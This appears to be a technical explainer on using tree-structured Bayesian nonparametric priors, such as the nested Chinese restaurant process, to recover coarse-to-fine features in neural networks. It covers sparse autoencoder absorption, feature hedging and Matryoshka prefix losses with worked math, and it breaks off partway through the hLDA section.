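# Tree-Structured Bayesian Nonparametric Priors for Finding Coarse-to-Fine Features in Neural Networks

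## What are coarse-to-fine features, and what is a Bayesian nonparametric prior?

Coarse-to-fine features are properties that a neural network represents at different levels of generality, such as a word being a female name and, more specifically, being the name "Lily". Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, would like to recover these features and arrange them in a tree, with specific features below general ones. A Bayesian nonparametric prior is a probability distribution over structures, such as groupings or trees, whose size isn't fixed in advance and can grow as data arrive. Statisticians have had priors that generate trees since the early 2000s. Interpretability researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders instead, which have a known weakness with hierarchical features.

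### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. These numbers rarely mean anything individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. An activation is then roughly a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. For the token "Lily", that sum might include a direction for female names and another for "Lily" itself.

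Most of the methods that follow are based on the assumption that every feature is a single direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists exceptions such as days and months, which some models represent as points on a circle in two dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find the directions from the activations alone. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

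$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. The vector $z$ has one entry for each unit of the SAE, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. These units are the latents. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction when it fires, meaning when $z_i$ is above zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise, on average over many activations, the loss

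$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which favours small and mostly zero entries in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. Some newer designs drop the L1 term and keep only the largest entries of $z$, so the user can choose L0 directly.

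The dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so any activation can be written as a weighted sum of those directions in infinitely many ways. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Requiring sparsity narrows the possible sums to those that use few terms. The resulting latents may not correspond to the network's features, so it helps to distinguish the two.

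### How a sparsity penalty damages general features

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call one feature the parent of another if it is present whenever the other is. For example, "female name" is a parent of "Lily" because it is present for every "Lily", as well as for other names. They use a short calculation to explain why an L1 penalty disfavors a dictionary that represents this relation correctly.

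Let $u$ and $v$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $u$ is the direction for female names and $v$ is the direction for "Lily". Suppose the activation is $u$ on "Sue" and $u+v$ on "Lily". The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. Suppose we change it so that the encoder of the female-name latent reads $u-\delta v$ instead of $u$, and the decoder of the Lily latent writes $v+\delta u$ instead of $v$, for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

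| Token | Activation | Female-name latent | Lily latent | Reconstruction | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sue" | $u$ | $1$ | $0$ | $u$ | $1$ |
| "Lily" | $u+v$ | $1-\delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta)u+(v+\delta u)=u+v$ | $2-\delta$ |

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the penalty on "Lily" falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. If "Lily" has probability $p_{11}$ and the other female names together have probability $p_{10}$, the expected penalty is $p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$. If "Lily" makes up 1% of tokens and the other names 3%, the expected penalty per token is 0.05 at $\delta=0$ and 0.04 at $\delta=1$. Training reduces the loss, so it moves $\delta$ towards 1. At $\delta=1$, the female-name latent represents every female name except "Lily", and the Lily latent includes both directions. This is called feature absorption, where a general latent fails to fire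 on cases that a more specific latent covers.

The calculation lets the Lily latent's decoder column grow longer than one, which the unit-length directions of Bricken and colleagues would not allow. With a column of length one along $u+v$, the latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty on "Lily" still drops from 2 to about 1.41. Shi and colleagues point out a more serious gap. The argument covers only one family of dictionaries, with features of equal strength at right angles and no bias terms, so it does not prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

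Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 fired when feature 0 appeared alone but not when both appeared. When feature 1 appeared 5% of the time without feature 0, the latent for feature 0 still fired when both appeared, but at about two thirds of its normal strength.

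The "Lily" example comes from a real network. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent does not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which each have their own latent.

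Chanin and colleagues studied how a similar gap in a latent's firing affects the behaviour of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. A latent that otherwise fires on words starting with S does not fire on "short", where a latent for that one word fires instead. Switching off the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The rates they report depend on hand-set thresholds and a single task, first-letter spelling, so the evidence that absorption happens is much stronger than the evidence for how common it is.

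Feature splitting reduces the number of active latents further. A latent that tracks a general feature in a small SAE is replaced in a larger one by several latents for specific cases. With enough latents, an SAE can have one for "Lily", one for "Sue" and one for every other female name, each with the direction $u$ included in its decoder column. Each name then needs only one active latent, and no latent represents female names in general. The loss doesn't discourage this, because it penalizes latents that fire on a token, not the number of latents in the dictionary.

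Latents can therefore split even where the data have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others on data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. So if someone infers a tree from how latents split, its shape may be partly due to the loss.

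Matryoshka SAEs order latents from general to specific by training nested prefixes of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation on their own, but the person training them has to choose the prefix lengths. Another remedy would be to penalize each new latent by an amount that depends on where it goes in the hierarchy. The standard way to express such a penalty in Bayesian statistics is a prior.

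### From prior to penalty

Bayesian inference starts with a model of how the data could have come about. The model contains unknowns $h$: the directions in a dictionary, say, or the assignment of tokens to groups. The likelihood $P(x \mid h)$ is the probability of the data $x$ if the unknowns take the value $h$. The prior $P(h)$ is the probability of $h$ before anyone has looked at the data. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of $h$ in the light of the data:

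$$P(h \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every $h$, and it is usually the expensive part. For groupings it is a sum over every possible way to divide the data, as Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, explain, which is out of reach for all but tiny data sets. One shortcut is to look only for the peak of the posterior, the single most probable value of $h$. This is the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, and it needs no denominator. Taking logarithms makes it the minimum of a loss:

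$$-\log P(h \mid x) = -\log P(x \mid h) \;-\; \log P(h) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

If the model adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to its reconstruction, the first term on the right is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, again up to a constant. The second term, which comes from the prior, corresponds to the penalty. *Regularized Laplacian Estimation and Fast Eigenvector Approximation* (2011) gives the two textbook cases, in which a Gaussian prior on regression coefficients leads to a squared penalty and a Laplace (double-exponential) prior leads to the L1 penalty. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) stresses that a Gaussian prior pulls the estimate towards the prior's centre, which need not be zero, even if that makes the coefficients larger. For a tree of features, one could, for example, centre the prior for a child's direction on its parent's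 direction.

The SAE loss can also be derived as a MAP estimate. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2025) derive it from a model in which many small contributions along fixed directions add up to the observed vector, and the total strength of these contributions has an exponential prior. If that prior has rate $\beta$, the penalty weight in the SAE loss is $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$.

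Suppose a single latent has observed strength $y$ along one direction, with noise of variance 1 and an exponential prior of rate $\beta$ on its true strength. The MAP estimate is $y-\beta$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.3$, an observed strength of 1 becomes 0.7, and an observed strength of 0.2 becomes exactly 0. A draw from the exponential prior is practically never exactly 0, so these zeros come from taking the peak of the posterior.

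*Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) points out that MAP solutions need not resemble draws from the prior. *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (2018) adds that using an L1 penalty does not imply a Laplace prior, since the posterior mean under a quite different prior can give nearly the same estimate. Deriving a penalty from a prior is therefore safer than inferring a prior from the penalty someone uses.

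### The Chinese restaurant process

The priors above concern strengths and coefficients. A prior over groupings must also handle an unknown number of groups. The usual approach is to fit several models, each with a different number of groups, and compare them. Bayesian nonparametric methods instead fit one model in which the number of groups is part of the posterior. The name "nonparametric" is slightly misleading because these models do have parameters, as Blei, Griffiths and Jordan (2007) remark in *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies*. They differ from parametric models in that the number of parameters can grow with the data.

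The basic example is the Chinese restaurant process (CRP). Data points are customers who enter a restaurant with infinitely many tables, one after another, and the customers at one table form one group. The first customer takes the first table. If $m_k$ people already sit at table $k$, customer $n$ chooses as follows:

$$P(\text{table } k) = \frac{m_k}{n-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new table}) = \frac{\alpha}{n-1+\alpha}$$

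The positive number $\alpha$ is the concentration parameter. If ten customers sit at tables of 5, 3 and 2, and $\alpha = 1$, the denominator for the eleventh customer is $10+1=11$. She joins one of the three tables with probabilities 5/11, 3/11 and 2/11, respectively, and opens a new one with probability 1/11. If she picks the largest table, the probabilities for the twelfth customer are 6/12, 3/12, 2/12 and 1/12. Larger tables are more likely to gain customers, but a new table is always possible.

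If we treat the negative natural logarithm of each probability as a penalty, the penalty is $-\log(5/11) \approx 0.79$ for joining the table of five and $-\log(1/11) \approx 2.40$ for opening a new table. The SAE loss has no such penalty for adding new structure.

To turn the CRP into a model of data, we give each table its own parameter, drawn from a common base distribution $G_0$. For activations, this parameter could be the centre of a cluster, with the activations at that table scattered around it. The expected number of occupied tables grows roughly as $\alpha \log N$ for $N$ data points, which for $\alpha=1$ means about 7 tables for a thousand points and 14 for a million. The user therefore still influences the number of groups by choosing $\alpha$, although Gershman and Blei note that one can also place a prior on $\alpha$ and infer it along with everything else.

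It may look odd that a prior for groupings should depend on who walks in first. It does not. Multiply the probabilities for all $N$ customers, and a division into $K$ groups of sizes $m_1,\dots,m_K$ has probability

$$\frac{\alpha^{K}\prod_{k=1}^{K}(m_k-1)!}{\prod_{i=1}^{N}(i-1+\alpha)}$$

The formula depends on the groups only through their sizes. For groups of 5, 3 and 2 with $\alpha=1$, it gives $4!\cdot 2!\cdot 1!/10! = 1/75{,}600$. Shuffling the data points leaves this probability unchanged, a property called exchangeability. *Feature allocations, probability functions, and paintboxes* (2013) describes it as the assumption that the labels of the data points are irrelevant for inference.

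Exchangeability also makes the model practical to fit. An algorithm can remove any data point from its group, treat it as the last customer to arrive, and reassign it using the formula above, weighted by how well each group explains the point. The assumption is reasonable for activations, since the SAE loss is an average over them and ignores their order.

The same distribution over groupings has a second description in which nobody arrives in sequence. Take a stick of length one, break off a random fraction, then break a random fraction off what remains, and so on without end:

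$$\beta_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1,\alpha), \qquad \pi_k = \beta_k\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}(1-\beta_j)$$

The Beta distribution here gives a number between 0 and 1 with mean $1/(1+\alpha)$, and $\pi_k$ is the length of piece $k$. With $\alpha=1$, every fraction is equally likely, and the expected lengths are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A larger $\alpha$ spreads the stick's length over more pieces. If we assign each data point independently to piece $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, the resulting groups have exactly the CRP distribution.

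If each piece also has a parameter drawn from $G_0$, the weighted collection of parameters is a random probability distribution, and the rule that generates it is the Dirichlet process. Averaging over the unknown weights and keeping only which items share a group gives the CRP. The stick version is often more convenient for computation because one can truncate it, which means stopping after a finite number of breaks and assigning the rest of the stick to the last piece.

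### One group per token, or several features

The CRP seats each customer at only one table, which is a major limitation for activations. *Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes* (Broderick, Jordan and Pitman, 2012) formally defines both partitions and feature allocations. A partition divides the data points into groups so that each point belongs to exactly one. A feature allocation lets a point belong to any finite number of groups, including none, and two groups may contain exactly the same points. Partitions are a special case of feature allocations.

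One partition of the five tokens "Lily", "Sue", "Tom", "girl" and "the" puts "Lily", "Sue" and "girl" together as female words, with "Tom" and "the" each in a group alone. A feature allocation can have overlapping groups, such as the female words ("Lily", "Sue", "girl"), the names ("Lily", "Sue", "Tom") and a group containing only "Lily", while "the" belongs to no group. An SAE's output has the form of a feature allocation. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-2B, an average of 20 to 320 latents were active per token, depending on the setting.

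The choice affects which hierarchies are possible. A single partition cannot include both a parent group and its child, because "Lily" would then belong to two groups. Blei and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a tree as a nested sequence of partitions, in which each group divides again at the next level. Their nested Chinese restaurant process places a CRP at every node, so "Lily" could pass from the root to a group of female words and then to a group of its own. But it would still follow only one path, so it could not also be on a separate branch for names.

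By contrast, the Indian buffet process, the standard nonparametric prior for feature allocations, lets each data point have any number of features, but it doesn't require the group for "Lily" to lie inside the group for female words.

Describing activations seems to require many features per token and an order among them. Prefix training imposes an order, using prefix lengths chosen by hand. Can a prior over trees supply the hierarchy instead?

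## How do prefix losses order features, and where do they fail?

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as a standard SAE and differs only in its loss. Bussmann and colleagues number the latents from 1 to $K$. If $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the first $m$ latents alone give the reconstruction $\hat{x}_m$, and the loss adds up the errors over a set $\mathcal{M}$ of prefix lengths:

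$$\hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

The set $\mathcal{M}$ always includes the full length $K$. If the SAE has an L1 penalty, each prefix adds a penalty on its own latents.

We can check the effect on absorption with the "Lily" example. There, the female-name latent fires at $1-\delta$ on "Lily", and the Lily latent's decoder makes up the missing $\delta u$. Now add a prefix that contains the female-name latent but not the Lily latent. Its reconstruction of "Lily" is $(1-\delta)u$, with a squared error of $1+\delta^2$. The full dictionary still reconstructs "Lily" exactly, so the two terms together come to

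$$(1+\delta^2) + \lambda(1-\delta) + \lambda(2-\delta)$$

This is smallest at $\delta=\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the female-name latent fires on "Lily" at 0.9 of its normal strength, whereas under the standard loss it does not fire at all.

More generally, if $a$ loss terms include the parent without the child and $b$ terms include both, the minimum is at $\delta=\lambda(a+b)/(2a)$, or at 1 if this value exceeds 1. Only the terms that include the parent without the child provide protection, so it depends on where the prefixes end.

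### Random and fixed prefixes

Noa Nabeshima, a joint first author of the Matryoshka paper, developed a version with random prefixes. Each training batch uses the full dictionary and nine prefixes with lengths drawn from a Pareto distribution with exponent 0.5, truncated at $K$. Before truncation, the chance that a sampled prefix has length at least $k$ is about $k^{-1/2}$, so latent 100 is in about a tenth of the sampled prefixes.

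That chance determines how much latent $k$ counts in training. Let $C_m$ be the average error of the first $m$ latents, and let $\Delta_k = C_{k-1}-C_k$ be the error that adding latent $k$ removes. For a random length $m$, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}[C_m] = C_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(m\ge k)\,\Delta_k$$

A given reduction in error lowers the total loss more the earlier it comes in the order, which favours putting the most useful latents first. For a dictionary of 25,000 latents, the weights decrease as follows.

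| Latent | Chance that a sampled prefix reaches it, before truncation | After truncation | Average number of loss terms per batch, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| 10 | 32% | 31% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 10% | 9.4% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 2.5% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.03 |

Without the full dictionary in every batch, latent 10,000 would receive a training signal in only about one batch in thirty.

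In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) derived a version of the identity above for nested dropout, the ancestor of prefix losses. This method draws a random cut-off at each training step and deletes every unit after it. They used a geometric distribution, so the chance of reaching a unit shrinks exponentially with its position. If the cut-off continues past each unit with probability 99%, it reaches unit 1,000 about four times in 100,000. The Pareto distribution suits a large dictionary better because it decays more slowly.

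They also proved that, for a linear autoencoder whose units must be orthonormal, nested dropout has a single best solution, the principal components of the data, which are the directions of greatest variance in decreasing order. An ordinary linear autoencoder finds the same subspace, but any invertible mixture of its units does equally well. The proof requires only that every cut-off length have some probability. It does not extend to SAEs, which have more latents than dimensions, but it suggests that prefix losses sort features by how much variance they explain. This is not quite the same as sorting them by generality. A parent occurs at least as often as its child, so the two orders will often agree, though they don't have to.

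In the fixed version, the researcher sets the prefix lengths before training. Bussmann and colleagues used 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 in their largest experiment. The first 2,048 latents appear in all five loss terms, the next 4,096 in four, and so on down to the last 34,816, which appear in one. The loss imposes no order within each group.

### What prefix training achieved

Bussmann and colleagues first tested random prefixes on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features with slight mixing, while a standard SAE absorbed the parent features. An independent rerun matched all 20 features with random prefixes and only 11 with a standard SAE.

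The main experiment used five Matryoshka SAEs, each with 65,536 latents, trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B over 500 million tokens of text. Their L0 values ranged from 20 to 320. All five used BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest latent values across a whole batch, instead of an L1 penalty. The comparison SAEs covered six other designs and came from SAEBench, a public collection of SAEs and tests.

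| At an L0 of 40 | Matryoshka | Standard BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first-letter spelling | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The loss of two percentage points is expected because absorption is an efficient way to reduce the number of active latents. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, its predictions were about as good as with standard SAEs at the larger L0 values. Matryoshka SAEs also did better on two tests of whether a concept has its own latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused two properties, such as being a nurse and being female, and measures how well switching off a few latents separates them. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the latents for one class leaves classifiers for the other classes unaffected. Training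 with five prefixes took about 50% longer.

The large drop in absorption comes from a single spelling task on one layer of one model. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, the best ground truth outside artificial data came from networks trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers know which board features to look for. Matryoshka SAEs showed no significant advantage on these networks, and at high L0 values they did slightly worse than other designs. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the chess network's 512 dimensions are too few for such high values to count as sparse.

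### How much the hand-set choices matter

In the same paper, Bussmann and colleagues varied several design choices, including the number of prefixes, in shorter runs of 200 million tokens. With three prefixes instead of five, the reconstructions preserved Gemma's predictions better, but absorption rose. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but Gemma's predictions and the interpretability of the latents got significantly worse. They concluded that the exact number isn't critical and that five is a reasonable compromise.

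Random prefix lengths did no better than fixed ones. On SAEs with about 16,000 latents and three, five or ten prefixes, random sampling gave similar scores overall and slightly lower scores on spurious correlation removal and on classification from a few latents. It also complicates training across several GPUs, so the main experiment used fixed lengths. The result is a little surprising, because random lengths should produce a smoother hierarchy, but the authors acknowledge that their tests may not be sensitive to that.

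Nabeshima chose the Pareto distribution without much optimization, and has asked whether another would work better or whether one could be learned during training. A run with 100 prefixes per batch instead of ten gave latents that looked similar at a glance. *Variational Nested Dropout* (2021) learns the cut-off distribution for nested dropout from data.

The loss terms can also have unequal weights. Bussmann and colleagues tried weighting each prefix by the number of latents it adds, which with their five lengths would give the shortest prefix a seventeenth of the full dictionary's weight. Gemma's predictions improved, but absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse. A milder reduction did better in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which gave each prefix 0.75 times the weight of the next longer one, so the shortest of five had about a third of the full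 weight. Over ten training runs per setting, this beat both equal weights and a standard SAE on targeted probe perturbation, feature splitting and classification from a single latent. Spurious correlation removal was again better with higher weights on the short prefixes, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain why this result differs from targeted probe perturbation, which tests much the same thing.

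Later SAEs use other prefix lengths. The release post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* describes SAEs for three Gemma models with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The first prefixes are short to make the most frequent features easier to study. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses 4,096, 16,384 and the full width for its Matryoshka baseline on Gemma-2-2B. The shortest prefixes used for that model therefore differ by a factor of 32.

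Prefix losses have become a common choice despite these problems. Google DeepMind used them for Gemma Scope 2, a public suite of SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also used prefixes of the trained dictionaries as starting points for models that span several layers. Much of the work in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) relies on this suite. But McDougall and colleagues still list whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting as an open problem. The team also says in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

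### Neighbours and strong children

Prefix training can protect a parent from absorption only if some prefix ends between the parent and the child. Nabeshima noted that this rarely happens when the two latents are close together in the ordering, and suspected that absorption persists in those cases.

The formula for $\delta$ lets us estimate how serious this is. Suppose the random version has 25,000 latents, $\lambda=0.1$, and the parent at position 100. If the child is at position 10,000, an average of 0.82 loss terms per batch contain the parent but not the child, and the best $\delta$ is about 0.11. If the child is at position 101, a prefix separates them in only about one batch in 220, and the formula gives a value far above 1, which means complete absorption. $\delta$ falls to a half when the child is at about position 158. These numbers hold only for the simple two-latent family of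 dictionaries, but the direction of the effect should be general. Parents and children that explain similar amounts of variance are likely to end up close together, where they have the least protection from absorption.

With fixed prefix lengths, any two latents in the same group share every loss term, so the loss does nothing to prevent absorption between them. In the Gemma experiment, the first group alone has 2,048 latents.

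A strong child can also come before its parent. Suppose the parent occurs on 30% of tokens with strength 2, and its child occurs on 15% of tokens with strength 10. Leaving out the parent's direction adds an average squared error of $0.3\times 2^2=1.2$, while leaving out the child's adds $0.15\times 10^2=15$. If the first prefix has room for only one latent, its best direction is the child's plus about a fifth of the parent's, so the specific feature comes first and includes part of the general one. Whether features in language models differ this much in strength is unknown, so this may be rare in practice.

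### Narrow prefixes mix children into the parent

A small dictionary with room only for the parent generally won't represent the parent correctly, but the argument for prefix training assumes that it will.

Suppose a parent has direction $p$ and two children, $c_1$ and $c_2$, that never occur together. When the parent is present, each child accompanies it 40% of the time, and it is alone the other 20%. All three directions are orthogonal unit vectors, the features add up, and the SAE has one latent and no offset. The direction with the smallest squared error is the leading eigenvector of the average of $xx^\top$. By symmetry it is proportional to $p+s(c_1+c_2)$ for some number $s$. Writing $\mu$ for the eigenvalue, we get

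$$1+0.8s=\mu, \qquad 0.4+0.4s=\mu s$$

and so

$$4s^2+3s-2=0, \qquad s=\frac{-3+\sqrt{41}}{8}\approx 0.43$$

The best single direction is therefore the parent plus about 0.43 of each child. This direction has an average squared error of 0.46 on tokens where the parent is present, compared with 0.80 for the pure parent direction. The latent fires at 1.22 when a child is present and at 0.86 when the parent is alone. In Nabeshima's artificial data, parent latents likewise tended to fire more strongly alongside their children. The child latents had small negative components along their siblings, which presumably cancel what the parent latent wrongly adds. Training on every possible prefix in every batch did not remove the mixing, so better sampling of prefix lengths would not remove it either.

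Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this effect feature hedging. In one experiment, a child feature fired 20% of the time its parent did, and an SAE with a single latent learned the parent's direction plus about a quarter as much of the child's. The eigenvector calculation gives 0.24 for this case. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because including some of the child's direction doesn't make the latent fire on more tokens. Hedging also occurred without a hierarchy when two features were negatively correlated, and the latent for one picked up a negative component of the other.

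To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would explain. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder direction should lose the component that a new latent now represents. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it did not reach zero even at 65,536. Short prefixes are in effect narrow SAEs, so the latents that should be the most general are also the most prone to hedging. In one case, the old latent that lost the most to a new stylesheet latent was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link stylesheets, among other things.

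Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two errors can be balanced against each other. With three equally common children in artificial data, Chanin and colleagues found that a weight of 0.25 on the short prefix made the errors nearly cancel. When the children accompanied the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise weight, the parent latent still hedged towards the most common child and lost a little to absorption by the rarest. They suggest a separate weight for each latent, which would add thousands of numbers to set or learn.

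The same balance may explain an odd result from Bussmann and colleagues. They tried to protect the early latents by stopping the longer prefixes' losses from updating them. Absorption decreased at low L0, but spurious correlation removal and classification from a few latents got worse. On Chanin and colleagues' account, those losses had been counteracting the hedging.

The mixed direction may not always be wrong. Nabeshima has pointed out that the three kinds of activation in the example form three clusters, and a latent for "any of these clusters" could reasonably point towards their middle. Their average is $p+0.4(c_1+c_2)$, almost exactly the direction found above. This average is the right centre for the parent group in a model that groups tokens, but the wrong parent direction in a model that adds features together. Prefix training uses a model that adds features, but in a narrow prefix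 it learns a direction close to the average.

### An order without parents

Even a perfect prefix order would not determine a tree, because it doesn't identify which earlier latent is the parent of a later one. "Lily" should come after "female name", but it will also come after latents for punctuation and computer code. If each latent can hang from the root or any earlier latent, an order of four latents is compatible with $4!=24$ trees, and an order of ten with more than 3.6 million.

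Bussmann and colleagues needed a separate procedure to draw trees. They trained SAEs of several sizes and compared latents in neighbouring sizes by how similarly they fired on tokens where the more specific latent was active. They counted scores above a hand-set threshold of 0.6 as parent-child links. Some latents had several parents, so the researchers kept only the strongest link to produce a tree. This discards structure that may be real, such as "Lily" being both a female word and a name.

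The latents themselves are also unstable. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B seven times in succession. After each run, they selected the smallest set of latents in the shortest prefix that accounted for 90% of that prefix's estimated effect on the model's predictions. For the next run, they kept only the encoder directions of that set, held them fixed and retrained everything else. Only 197 latents, out of a dictionary of about 65,000, were in both of the last two selections. This suggests that much of what appears at the general end of the order depends on the run. But 197 is not an estimate of how many features independent runs would share, because the procedure considers only the early latents and gives those it carries over a head start.

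## How does the nested Chinese restaurant process learn a tree?

The nested Chinese restaurant process (nCRP) is a prior over trees in which every data point follows a path down from the root. The tree consists of the paths the data points take. Fitting the model means finding paths that explain the data well. These paths determine each node's parent, which a prefix order does not specify.

*Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process* (Blei, Griffiths and colleagues, 2003) introduced the nCRP for trees of a fixed depth. A later paper by Blei and colleagues removed the limit on depth. Both papers apply the nCRP to text, so the data points in this section are documents. *Modeling Document and Section Hierarchies in Embedding Space* (2026) still begins its list of hierarchical priors for text with the nCRP.

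### A restaurant at every node

The nested Chinese restaurant process is set in an imaginary city with infinitely many restaurants, each with infinitely many tables. One restaurant is the root. Every table has a card with the name of another restaurant, and no restaurant appears on more than one card, so the restaurants form a tree. A visitor chooses a table in the root restaurant by the CRP rule, goes to the restaurant on its card the next evening, and chooses a table there by the same rule, counting only earlier visitors to that restaurant.

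If $n$ earlier documents reached a node and $n_k$ of them continued to its child $k$, the next document to arrive there continues to $k$ with probability $n_k/(n+\alpha)$ and opens a new child with probability $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$.

Suppose the tree has three levels, $\alpha=1$, and four documents already have paths. From the root, three went to node A and one to node B. Of the three at A, two continued to A1 and one to A2, while the one at B continued to B1. The fifth document has six possible paths.

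| Path below the root | First step | Second step | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A1 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 0.30 |
| A, then A2 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0.15 |
| A, then a new node | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0.15 |
| B, then B1 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| B, then a new node | 1/5 | 1/2 | 0.10 |
| A new branch | 1/5 | 1 | 0.20 |

The most common path is also the most probable one for the next document. A new branch at the top is slightly more probable than a new node under A, which may be surprising. In general, if $n_A$ of $n$ documents went through A, the probability of going to A and then opening a new node is

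$$\frac{n_A}{n+\alpha}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{n_A+\alpha} \;=\; \frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}\cdot\frac{n_A}{n_A+\alpha}$$

The first factor on the right is the probability of a new top branch, and the second is close to 1 when A has many documents. With 1,000 documents, 600 of them at A, the two probabilities differ by less than 0.2%, and the penalty for either choice is about 6.9. The nCRP therefore penalizes new nodes, but the penalty hardly depends on their depth as long as many documents share the path above them. The data almost entirely determine whether a new node should be general or specific.

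Like the CRP, the nCRP is exchangeable, because the probability of the whole tree is a product of CRP probabilities, one for each node. For the first four documents, this product is $1/12$ at the root times $1/6$ at A, or $1/72$, regardless of the order in which the documents arrive.

### From paths to words

Hierarchical latent Dirichlet allocation (hLDA) uses the tree of paths to model documents by giving every node a topic, which is a probability distribution over the words of a vocabulary. Its predecessor, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), has a flat list of topics, and each document mixes them in its own proportions. In hLDA, a document mixes only the topics on its path.

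The full model generates a collection of documents as follows:

1. For every node $k$ of the infinite tree, draw a topic $\phi_k \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\eta)$.
2. For every document $d$, draw a path $c_d \sim \mathrm{nCRP}(\alpha)$.
3. Draw the document's distribution over levels, $\theta_d \sim \mathrm{GEM}(m,\pi)$.
4. For each word of the document, draw a level $z$ from $\theta_d$, then draw the word from the topic at level $z$ of the path $c_d$.

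The Dirichlet distribution in the first step generates random probability distributions over the vocabulary. A small $\eta$ gives topics that concentrate on a few words. GEM is a stick-breaking rule like the one for the Dirichlet process, with two parameters instead of one:

$$V_\ell \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(m\pi,\,(1-m)\pi\big)$$

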